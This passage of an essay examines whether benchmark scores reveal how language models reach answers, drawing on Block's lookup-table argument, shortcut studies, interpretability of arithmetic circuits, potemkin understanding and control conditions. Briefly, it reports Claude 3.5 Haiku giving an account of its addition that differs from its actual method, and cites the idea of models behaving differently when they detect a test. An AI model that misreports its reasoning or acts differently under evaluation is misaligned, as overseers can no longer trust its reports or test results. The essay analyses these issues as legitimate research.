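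Block uses another imaginary case to argue that psychologism does not require machines to think the way people do. We meet Martians who behave just like us, trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species process information very differently, as if engineers had made different choices in designing them. For example, one design might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate them into an artificial logical language, which simplifies the rules of inference but adds the work of translation.

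Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His thesis is only that at least one kind of process cannot produce intelligent behaviour. On his argument, finding that a language model works differently from a brain would not show that the model lacks intelligence. A critic would also have to show that the model's process is poor in a way comparable to a lookup table's. Dismissing the model merely for being different would be what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias.

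The argument is much less useful for judging processes between these extremes. Block also imagined a robot that behaves like you by using a detailed theory of your psychology to calculate what you would do, and suggested that it arguably would not be thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber writes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that Block has since said this claim goes too far.

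### A table too big for the universe

Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible strings of 1,000 words is

$$20{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}301}$$

Most of these strings are nonsense. Block roughly estimates that counting only meaningful sentences leaves $10^{1{,}500}$ possible hour-long conversations. Either number is far too large to store, since the physical limits Shieber cites allow the universe to hold only about $10^{120}$ bits of information.

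Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition was supposed to express what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every conceivable case. He also speculates that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit in a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that the limit on information holds however finely matter divides.

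Shieber accepts Block's logical point but asks what passing the test would show in the universe we live in. He treats the test as a sample from all possible conversations. Suppose we say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of them, and we try it on $k$ conversations chosen at random. If it lacks the capacity, the probability that it will still reply sensibly in more than three-quarters of the sample is less than

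$$e^{-k/16}$$

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000, so good results are strong evidence of how a system would do in conversations it hasn't had.

A lookup machine with that capacity would need stored replies for a large share of all possible conversations, and the number of possible conversations doubles with every extra bit of information. A store of $C$ bits can therefore handle only conversations of up to about $\log_2 C$ bits. Shieber generously allows the universe $10^{200}$ bits, which gives a limit of about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the machine would fail after about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) later calculates a limit of 37 seconds for a store as large as the universe, or 27 seconds if signals need time to cross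 the store. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

Block had considered a related proposal to add to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth. He replied that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition is about what happens inside the system. Shieber can agree with that, because Block's argument is about what intelligence is and his own is about what counts as evidence for it. He claims only that the system's behaviour can show whether it meets the condition.

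Shieber's argument rules out complete tables, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that there may be other physically possible ways to simulate intelligence without having it. Block himself suggested a machine that combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would only have to do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads sentences and changes the subject.

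The argument also requires the judge to be free to ask anything. Shieber notes that a judge who stays on topics the program can handle learns nothing about its general capacity, and compares this to a "cooked demo". A published benchmark with fixed questions is much closer to a cooked demo than to Turing's test. Each of the 14,042 questions in MMLU has four options, so each answer can be stored in two bits and the whole key in about 3.5 kilobytes. A program that contained the key could score 100% if the questions always came in the same order. Unlike Block's machine, such a program is physically possible, which is why contamination is a practical problem.

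### Critics of the verdict

Other critics think Block misjudged his machine. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that it lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On this view, the example supports a form of behaviourism, and a system's internal processes could be chaotic as far as psychology is concerned.

For this reply to work, a critic has to name something intelligent that people do in ordinary conversation and that the machine would fail to do. One candidate is talking about this morning's news, which happened after the programmers had finished. Block answers that intelligence does not require knowledge of current events, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years.

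The time limit is a better candidate, because the machine can't respond once its recorded conversations end. Block points out that people have limits too, and that no human being could pass a test lasting 500 years. A critic might object that people could go on for ever but for death, boredom and limited memory. But this requires separating a person's mechanism for language from the mechanisms for memory and motivation, and a behaviourist isn't entitled to talk about those. This is a good defence of Block's claim about the definition, but the machine and a person would still behave differently in the second hour, so a tester who suspected a lookup table could detect it by continuing the conversation.

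Some critics accept that the machine behaves intelligently and conclude that it may well be intelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the team of programmers is a distraction. If scientists one day wrote a program that accurately modelled a human mind, another program could convert it into a table by working out every reply in advance. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the original program with a shorter lifespan, so he thinks we can't dismiss the possibility that it is intelligent.

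The addition table makes this hard to accept. Somebody may have filled it by running the adding program 8,100 times, but looking up 57 later involves no further adding. McDermott could reply that we should judge the table as a whole, not the simple program that searches it. But how a table was made still does not seem to determine what happens when someone uses it.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and accepts that such a machine thinks. He imagines replacing your brain with a computer that runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists what your body should do in response to every possible input, and which sheet to open next. Pelczar argues that natural selection favoured brains mainly for how their outputs depend on their inputs, whatever the wiring in between, and that thinking consists in having outputs that depend on inputs in the right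 way. He treats consciousness separately.

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had objected that a lookup table is static, whereas a person's thoughts on Monday help shape their responses on Tuesday. Pelczar replies that the computer's past matters too, because earlier inputs determine which sheet is open now. He adds that if a demon had written down all your brain's possible responses before you were born, you would still have a mind. This weakens the objection that the table's responses are fixed in advance, but it does not show that searching a list is enough for thought. That depends on whether thinking depends partly on how a system gets from input to output, which Block and Pelczar disagree about.

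### What a finite test leaves open

People who use benchmarks do not have to settle that dispute. Block's thesis is that behaviour does not define intelligence. Someone can reject that thesis and still believe that a finite test does not identify the process behind the answers. Pelczar thinks that both the spreadsheets and the brain they replaced can think, but he could not tell from the behaviour which of them was producing it.

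Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, provides a definition that makes the second claim precise. His own subject is whether tests can show that a model follows the norms its developers intended, but the definition works equally well for hypotheses about how a system computes its answers. An *evaluation regime* $E$ is a finite testing procedure, including a rule for what the evaluator records. Each hypothesis $\theta$ about the system gives a probability $P_\theta(D)$ to every record $D$ that the procedure could produce. Two hypotheses $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are *behaviourally equivalent* under $E$ if

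$$P_{\theta}(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for all } D \in \mathcal{D}_E$$

where $\mathcal{D}_E$ is the set of possible records. The test can verify a hypothesis only if no rival hypothesis is equivalent to it.

Suppose $E$ consists of two-digit sums. A system might look up the answers in a table or add the digits. A perfect score has probability 1 under either hypothesis, so the two are equivalent under $E$. Adding a three-digit sum to the test would distinguish them, because the table doesn't include it, but a system with a larger table would also get a perfect score. We can't infer from equivalence under $E$ how the systems would behave on questions outside it.

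Equivalence also depends on what the evaluator records. Two models that each get 900 out of 1,000 questions right have the same score, but if they failed on entirely different questions, one is right and the other wrong on 200 questions. An evaluator who kept every answer would see this. Response times can reveal further differences. A program that adds by counting upwards one at a time takes longer over 23 + 94 than over 23 + 14, while a program that looks up the answer in a table takes about as long over either. McDermott points out that to imitate Aunt Bertha, Block's machine would have to store a delay with each reply, since she would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. But a programmer can build in such delays, so response times cannot establish whether two systems work the same way inside either.

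Two systems can give the same answers to every possible question and still work differently inside. For example, counting upwards and adding by columns are both correct methods of addition, so no test of their answers could distinguish them. Researchers have also found neural networks that learned different algorithms for the same arithmetic task.

Real tests show even less than the definition suggests, because an evaluator sees only one record, not the probability of every possible record. A program that gets 81 of the 8,100 two-digit sums wrong has about a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 sums drawn at random. Two systems with perfect scores may therefore behave differently even on the kind of question tested.

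A test can still rule processes out. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ sums of two ten-digit numbers. If an evaluator picks 1,000 of them at random after a one-kilobyte program is written, and the program gets them all right, it can't be looking the answers up in a table. This is Shieber's argument on a smaller scale, and it works because the evaluator knows the program's size and chooses from a vast range of questions. But more than one process could still produce this result. A program that adds correctly except when both numbers end in 777 would pass the same test 99.9% of the time.

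### When the difference matters

If a shop's customers always buy two items, each priced between $10 and $99, the shopkeeper has no reason to care whether the till adds the prices or looks up the total in a table. The difference matters once a price reaches $100, because the table has no entry for it. Anyone who knows how the till works can predict this failure, but its perfect record on lower prices is not enough to predict it.

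One of Block's examples has the same structure. A man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so that in effect they are playing each other. Block uses the example to show that a performance can merely echo someone else's intelligence. It also shows that success can depend on narrow conditions, because Jones would have to choose his own moves if one grandmaster went home.

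Knowing the process also helps predict what else will go wrong. A mistake in one entry of the addition table spoils one answer, but an adding program that fails to carry from the units column gets 3,645 of the 8,100 sums wrong, which is every sum whose last digits add up to ten or more. After seeing it fail on 27 + 35, someone who knew the method could list the other failures without further testing.

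With language models it is much harder to tell when conditions have left the tested range. Anyone can see that 123 has three digits, but the range of medical questions that an exam represents has no such clear boundary. In *MedRoundsQA*, removing the answer options was enough to lower models' scores. If a model can recognise tests, ordinary use may also fall outside the tested range. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a model that depends on incidental features of a test from one that changes its behaviour to pursue different objectives when it detects a test. The two can behave identically during the test, but a developer would need to correct them in different ways.

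## What have experiments found about how models reach their answers?

Nobody writes the procedure a neural network follows, so researchers have to discover it by experiment. Sometimes they can infer it from the network's mistakes. When a network makes almost no mistakes, they can examine its internal activity, or train it on a related task and see what carries over.

### Guessing from shared words

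McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied systems that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second.

The second method is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. In MNLI, a large benchmark for this task, the first sentence contained all the words of the second in 2,419 training examples, and the rule was right for 2,158 of them, or 89%. Even the 261 exceptions were weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contained a negation, so a system could keep the rule and learn a second shortcut about negation.

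McCoy and colleagues wrote a test to distinguish systems that use the shortcut from systems that have the ability. It has 30,000 pairs of sentences, and in half of them the shared words are misleading, as in "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The researchers tried four systems that had done well on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. All four were nearly always right when the shared words pointed to the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the misleading pairs, where guessing would have given 50%. Their average accuracy over the whole test would have been close to 50%, which would have looked like guessing even though they were following a rule.

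BERT did somewhat better than the others, but it still accepted every inference of the kind "The judge called the lawyer, so the lawyer called the judge". Other research had found that BERT could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT therefore probably had the information it needed for this task but did not use it. When McCoy and colleagues added sentences like theirs to the training data, the systems made fewer of these mistakes, so the original data were at least part of the cause.

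### Two ways to add on a circle

A shortcut like this shows up in the model's mistakes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared networks that had learned to do the same sums by different methods. They trained small Transformers on addition that starts again from 0 at 59, as the hours on a clock start again at 12. There are 3,481 such sums. In most of the networks, training arranged the numbers around a circle, or around several circles with different spacing.

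Some networks then used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock method, which is how people work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Each number corresponds to an angle, and the network adds the two angles. Since it stores a number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, it needs a formula from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

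This involves multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A Transformer can do that with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of its input. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score and chooses the highest. For the numbers $a$ and $b$, the score from one circle is

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The score peaks when $c$ is the correct sum.

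Other networks used the Pizza method, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the point halfway between 1 and 5. The point halfway between 8 and 10 lies towards 9, at the other end of the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is closest to. The points closest to one line form two opposite slices of a pizza. The score is now

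$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a - b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the distance from the centre to the halfway point, and it is the method's weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both halfway points fall on the centre even though the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

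The researchers also used the extra factor to identify which method a network had learned. In one network, they fixed the attention so that it could not do the multiplication. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in that network's scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%. Changing the attention strength or the width of a network could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks learned neither.

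According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, though they do so in different ways. Under this theorem, we can identify a whole number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour.

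### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added 36 and 59. The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity they could match to a meaning such as "a number ending in 6".

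Researchers found that a language model added 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other used a memorised table to find the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Yet the features behind its answer in that conversation were the same rough sum and table of last digits. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through parameter adjustments that made correct answers more likely, and nothing in the training required the two to match. One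 exchange with a model that is now old does not show how often such descriptions are wrong, but it is a good reason to check them before accepting them.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could accurately predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits, without knowing what kept the planets in them. Newton's law of gravity later explained the orbits and also let people calculate things they couldn't get from Kepler's ellipses alone, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity.

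Researchers trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, reasoning that a network that had already learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples. When they gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

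In a larger experiment, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One of them was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five left out distance altogether.

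The task was at least possible, since a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law in all five samples. That method had a slight advantage, however, because the network had to infer these quantities from the orbits, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two of the true forces from each system in the test. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and again got a formula that was not Newton's.

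In one experiment, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given 450 positions of a planet and the force on it at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have done badly because they didn't recognise the problem, rather than because they hadn't learned the law of gravitation.

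Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as any other two, so the network had to learn which places were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate measure of distance, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

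Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how much of the orbit they were given. When a network had the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely. When it had only two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less precisely. The same design therefore learned something like Kepler's description from 100 positions and something like Newton's from two.

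The networks that were given more of the orbit also made better predictions. A benchmark for predicting orbits would therefore rank a Keplerian model above a Newtonian one, although only Newton's law would help with a question about forces. These experiments used simpler orbits than the original study, and a network does not necessarily use the information that researchers can find in it. But the experiments show that the original failure was not a fixed limit of Transformers.

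### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Examiners usually assume that someone who can define a concept can also recognise an example of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption depends on the kinds of mistakes people make. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the definition will expose the mistake.

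They call a set of questions a *keystone* if a person could answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. Let $f$ be the way a system sorts statements and examples into correct and incorrect, $f^*$ the right way, and $S$ a keystone. The system has "potemkin understanding" if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

A model with "Potemkin understanding" passes a test that would convince us that a person understood a concept, but gets other cases wrong. The term comes from Potemkin villages, which were fake façades.

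Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not follow it. When asked whether the lines rhymed, it correctly said no.

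*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports a figure of 0.55 for classification, which is double the error rate, so that guessing would score 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the failures look larger than they are. The post halves the figures for producing and editing examples too, which is probably a mistake, since the doubling applies only to tasks where guessing is right half the time.

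Its more important objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions that they cannot apply, and plenty of people could define a Shakespearean sonnet but not write one. Without human results, we cannot tell how much of the 40% is specific to language models. Mancoridis and colleagues point to individual failures that no one who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required correct answers about several examples as well as a definition, and found that models passing it did only modestly better on further examples. So the study is good evidence that a correct definition from these models was a weaker sign than we might expect that they could use the concept, but it is weaker evidence that people are very different.

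In a further test, the models judged examples they had produced. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

### Which failures persist in newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a broader set of such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one, the two answers agreed about 94% of the time. For deliberate non-examples, they agreed about 84% of the time. The average rate of disagreement was therefore about 11%, close to the 11% in the earlier study, but the concepts and most of the models were different, so the comparison can't show whether models had improved.

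The models did much worse on some of the other tests. In one, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then answer its own question. The average agreement was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Either the models often failed to write the requested question, or they wrote it and then chose a wrong option.

However, a low rate of contradiction does not show that a model understands a concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig also used a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes by language models, and found that more consistent models tended to repeat more of them. This may be because a model with a wrong but stable idea of a disease will give the same wrong answer each time.

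Newer models still accept faulty definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms and asked models whether they were correct. All the models missed the problem in 69 of the altered definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a bad definition that at least one simpler model rejected. One definition described a standby component as starting up when a failure occurs, without specifying that the failure has to be in the main component. The study suggests that the reasoning models knew enough to fill the gap without treating it as an error. The failure may therefore come from knowing a great deal rather than too little, as it can when human experts proofread work in their own subject.

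*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three models five attempts each at a multi-stage physics test. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro once. Five attempts are far too few to rank the models, but the models tended to fail at different stages, so their difficulties probably have more than one cause. Faulty reasoning is still common among small models. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tested some of them on logic problems with altered wording and symbols, and found that all but one had trouble with the reasoning in questions based on a law school admission test.

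These failures are mostly subtler than BERT's, and some occur in models that perform very well on other tasks. Models were still using concepts inconsistently and accepting plausible statements uncritically well into 2026. Developers have since released better models than the ones tested, so the best current models may not fail at the same rates.

### Fodor's sceptical case

Results like these led some researchers to doubt that rising scores reflected greater ability at all. In February 2025, Fodor gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Line Goes Up?*. He argued that developers fit their models to well-known benchmarks, and that few benchmark makers check whether their questions predict success at anything else. He also argued that language models learn superficial rules instead of the structure of a problem, so they fail when the problem changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

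Changing the names and numbers in a set of school mathematics problems lowered models' scores by 1 to 9 percentage points, and adding irrelevant information lowered them by up to 65 percentage points. In another study, the language model BERT solved logic problems almost perfectly when researchers generated the test problems in the same way as the training examples. When they generated the same kind of problem slightly differently, BERT's accuracy fell sharply, in the hardest cases nearly to the level of guessing.

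Other studies cast doubt on whether models reach their answers through the reasoning they write out. Training a model to write intermediate steps raised its accuracy on an arithmetic task from 79% to 95%, but replacing the steps with meaningless filler lowered it only to 94%. The extra tokens seem to have helped by letting the model do more computation, regardless of their content.

Fodor expected much the same of the new reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. He thought they imitated steps from their training data and used learned rules to pick promising solutions. This would help with some problems but would not teach them a problem's structure. He wanted independent tests on new problems before anyone treated their high scores as a general improvement. That was sensible at the time, though his own figures already showed some sign of progress. Irrelevant information lowered the score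 of an early version of o1 by 17 points, compared with up to 65 for other models.

His doubts about benchmarks have held up well. Unequal preparation for a test can still change how models rank, and a high exam score is still weak evidence of how a model would treat a patient. His doubts about the models have held up much less well, because models have since solved new problems far harder than the ones he had in mind. What remains of his argument depends on whether relying on rules of thumb is a failing.

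### Can a set of heuristics be an ability?

A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that usually works but isn't guaranteed to. Fodor contrasts heuristics with true reasoning, which he thinks requires a model of the problem's structure and definite operations on its parts. On this view, a language model shown to use heuristics lacks the ability in question.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by a method that no school teaches but that is sound. It combines a rough sum, which is usually wrong as an answer, with the last digit, which alone leaves ten or more possibilities. Together they give the right answer whenever the rough sum is less than five away from it. As Block argued with his example of imaginary Martians, an unfamiliar process can still be intelligent.

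The model also used parts of this method in many other settings. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model read a table of astronomical observations, where it had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time that ended in 6. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A memorised list of sums could not easily produce these results, because the citation is not written as a sum.

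The word-overlap rule is also a heuristic, but nothing in the systems that McCoy and colleagues tested reliably corrected it when it was wrong. In Haiku, the last digit corrects the rough sum, and in a Pizza network, each circle compensates where the others are weak. A collection of heuristics comes close to an ability when its parts make up for one another's errors over the whole range of the task. This is a matter of degree, so "Can it add?" will have no simple answer for some systems.

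The ability may also be narrower than its name suggests. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of Othello games, and the moves the networks rated most likely were nearly always legal. When the researchers further trained one network to reproduce the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but its mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move without tracking every piece.

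This partial knowledge was also useful for other tasks. A Transformer first trained on Othello games reached 95.6% accuracy when it was later trained to identify which player had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the same design without the earlier training. So a network whose model of the game is far from complete can still have learned much more than a list of legal moves.

Fodor is right that structure matters when a problem goes beyond what a system has practised. Haiku's rough sums, for example, might be too inaccurate for long numbers. Its mistakes would also differ from those of a program that fails to carry, because a bad estimate could make the answer ten too high as well as ten too low.

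### Problems with no known answer

The strongest evidence against Fodor's view of the models comes from research mathematics. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

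By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about functions that use only polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another such function can reverse the first. A counterexample must meet this condition but send two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

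These results avoid most of the problems with benchmark scores. Contamination cannot explain the success, because nobody knew the answers, so the training data could not have contained them. A shortcut like word overlap cannot explain it either, because such shortcuts rely on clues that tend to go with certain answers on a particular test, and an unsolved problem has no answer key. Fodor had complained that FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, checks only a final number, which a model might reach by bad reasoning, but mathematicians can check every step of a proof.

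Solving an open problem is also much more direct evidence of ability than passing an exam. A medical exam stands in for treating patients, and we need many assumptions to get from one to the other. Solving an open problem is part of mathematical research, so we don't need a test set, a metric or a ranking to conclude that these systems are capable of original mathematics.

A solved problem does not show how reliable a system is. If a developer tried a model on 200 open problems and it solved two, we would hear about the two. To estimate the success rate, we would need to know how many problems people tried, how many attempts each one took and how much help they gave the model. A benchmark makes this easier because it counts the failures too. But even a low success rate would be remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and it would show that the ability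 exists.

The discoveries are also compatible with the failures in simpler tests. A system that can refute a famous conjecture may still misjudge a definition or contradict itself about an easy question, just as a strong mathematician may make mistakes in arithmetic. But we have much less experience of which mistakes to expect from language models than from mathematicians, so a model's success on a very hard problem is a poor guide to which easier ones it will get wrong.

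The proof is a poor record of how the model found it, because even human mathematicians usually leave out their false starts. Asking the model may not help much either, as Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 showed. The model might have combined techniques from distant fields, tried a vast number of ideas and discarded the bad ones, or done something we have no name for yet. Fodor could therefore still say that these models work by heuristics, but if heuristics can settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, it no longer makes sense to call them superficial.

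## Can better tests or a look inside the model supply what scores leave out?

To find out how a model gets its answers, researchers can change the test so that different processes would give different results, or examine the model's internal activity. Psychologists used the first method long before there were computers, most famously with a horse called Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A committee looked for trickery in 1904 and found none, and Hans often gave strangers the right answer too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with blinkers that stopped him from seeing the questioner. Hans nearly always failed in both cases. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward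 slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without realising it, when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten up.

Using a questioner who does not know the answer is a *control condition*, a version of an experiment that removes one possible cause of the result and keeps everything else the same. Asking more sums would not have helped, because Hans could have kept answering correctly for anyone who knew the answers. The control showed that his right answers did not come from arithmetic. It also led Pfungst to discover that Hans could read tiny movements, an ability nobody had set out to test.

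A control only tests an explanation that somebody has thought of. The committee had looked for deliberate signals and missed the involuntary ones. *MedRoundsQA* similarly removed one kind of help by taking the answer options out of medical questions, but a model might still pick up hints from their wording.

### What a system could score without looking

A *blind baseline* is the score a system would get without the input it is supposed to use. For example, a program that calls every record in R-Judge unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Researchers usually measure a blind baseline by hiding the input, for instance by asking a model about a picture it hasn't been shown. This shows how well that model guesses, but another model might guess better.

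Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, instead calculate the most that any blind system could expect to score. Their test uses high-speed videos of droplets falling past a printed ruler, and one of the questions is how far apart the ruler's marks are. A third of the test items use the true distance. In another third, the ruler's labels make the marks stand for half that distance, and in the rest for twice as much. A model that never looks at the ruler cannot know which version it has, and any answer it gives is right for at most one of them. It therefore can't expect to score more than a third. In general, if version $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of the test, then

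$$\text{expected blind score} \le \max_j p_j$$

If 60% of the items used the true distance, a blind model could score 60%. The limit holds only if the right answers are far enough apart that no answer counts as correct for two versions, and nothing else in the video or prompt reveals the version.

Asking only for the droplet's speed would have been a much weaker test. Every droplet fell from a height of 6.6 cm, so each reached about 1.1 metres per second. A model that always gave that answer, without using the videos, would have been within 10% of the measured speed in most of them.

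### Why one change is not enough

A blind baseline shows whether a score needs explaining. To learn which inputs a system uses, researchers can try *paired probes*, changes to the input that call for different responses.

To work out the speed in the droplet videos, a system has to multiply the pixels the droplet crosses per frame by the millimetres per pixel, which it gets from the ruler, and by the frames per second, which the prompt states. For example, a droplet that crosses 10 pixels per frame, at 0.1 mm per pixel and 1,000 frames per second, is moving at 1,000 mm, or one metre, per second.

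Suppose we double the distance that the ruler's marks stand for. A system that measures the speed should double its answer. If the answer stays the same, the system may be ignoring only the ruler, or it may be ignoring everything and giving the answer "one metre per second" every time. To find out which, we can double the size of the whole picture, including the ruler. The droplet now crosses twice as many pixels, but each pixel stands for half the distance, so the correct speed does not change. A system that follows the droplet but ignores the ruler will double its answer anyway.

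| System | Ruler's distances doubled | Picture enlarged to twice the size | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Always gives the same answer | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

No single column distinguishes all four systems. Two of them have identical results in the first two columns and differ only in the third.

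Khanbayov and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that a system's answer is a product of its $n$ inputs, each raised to a fixed power:

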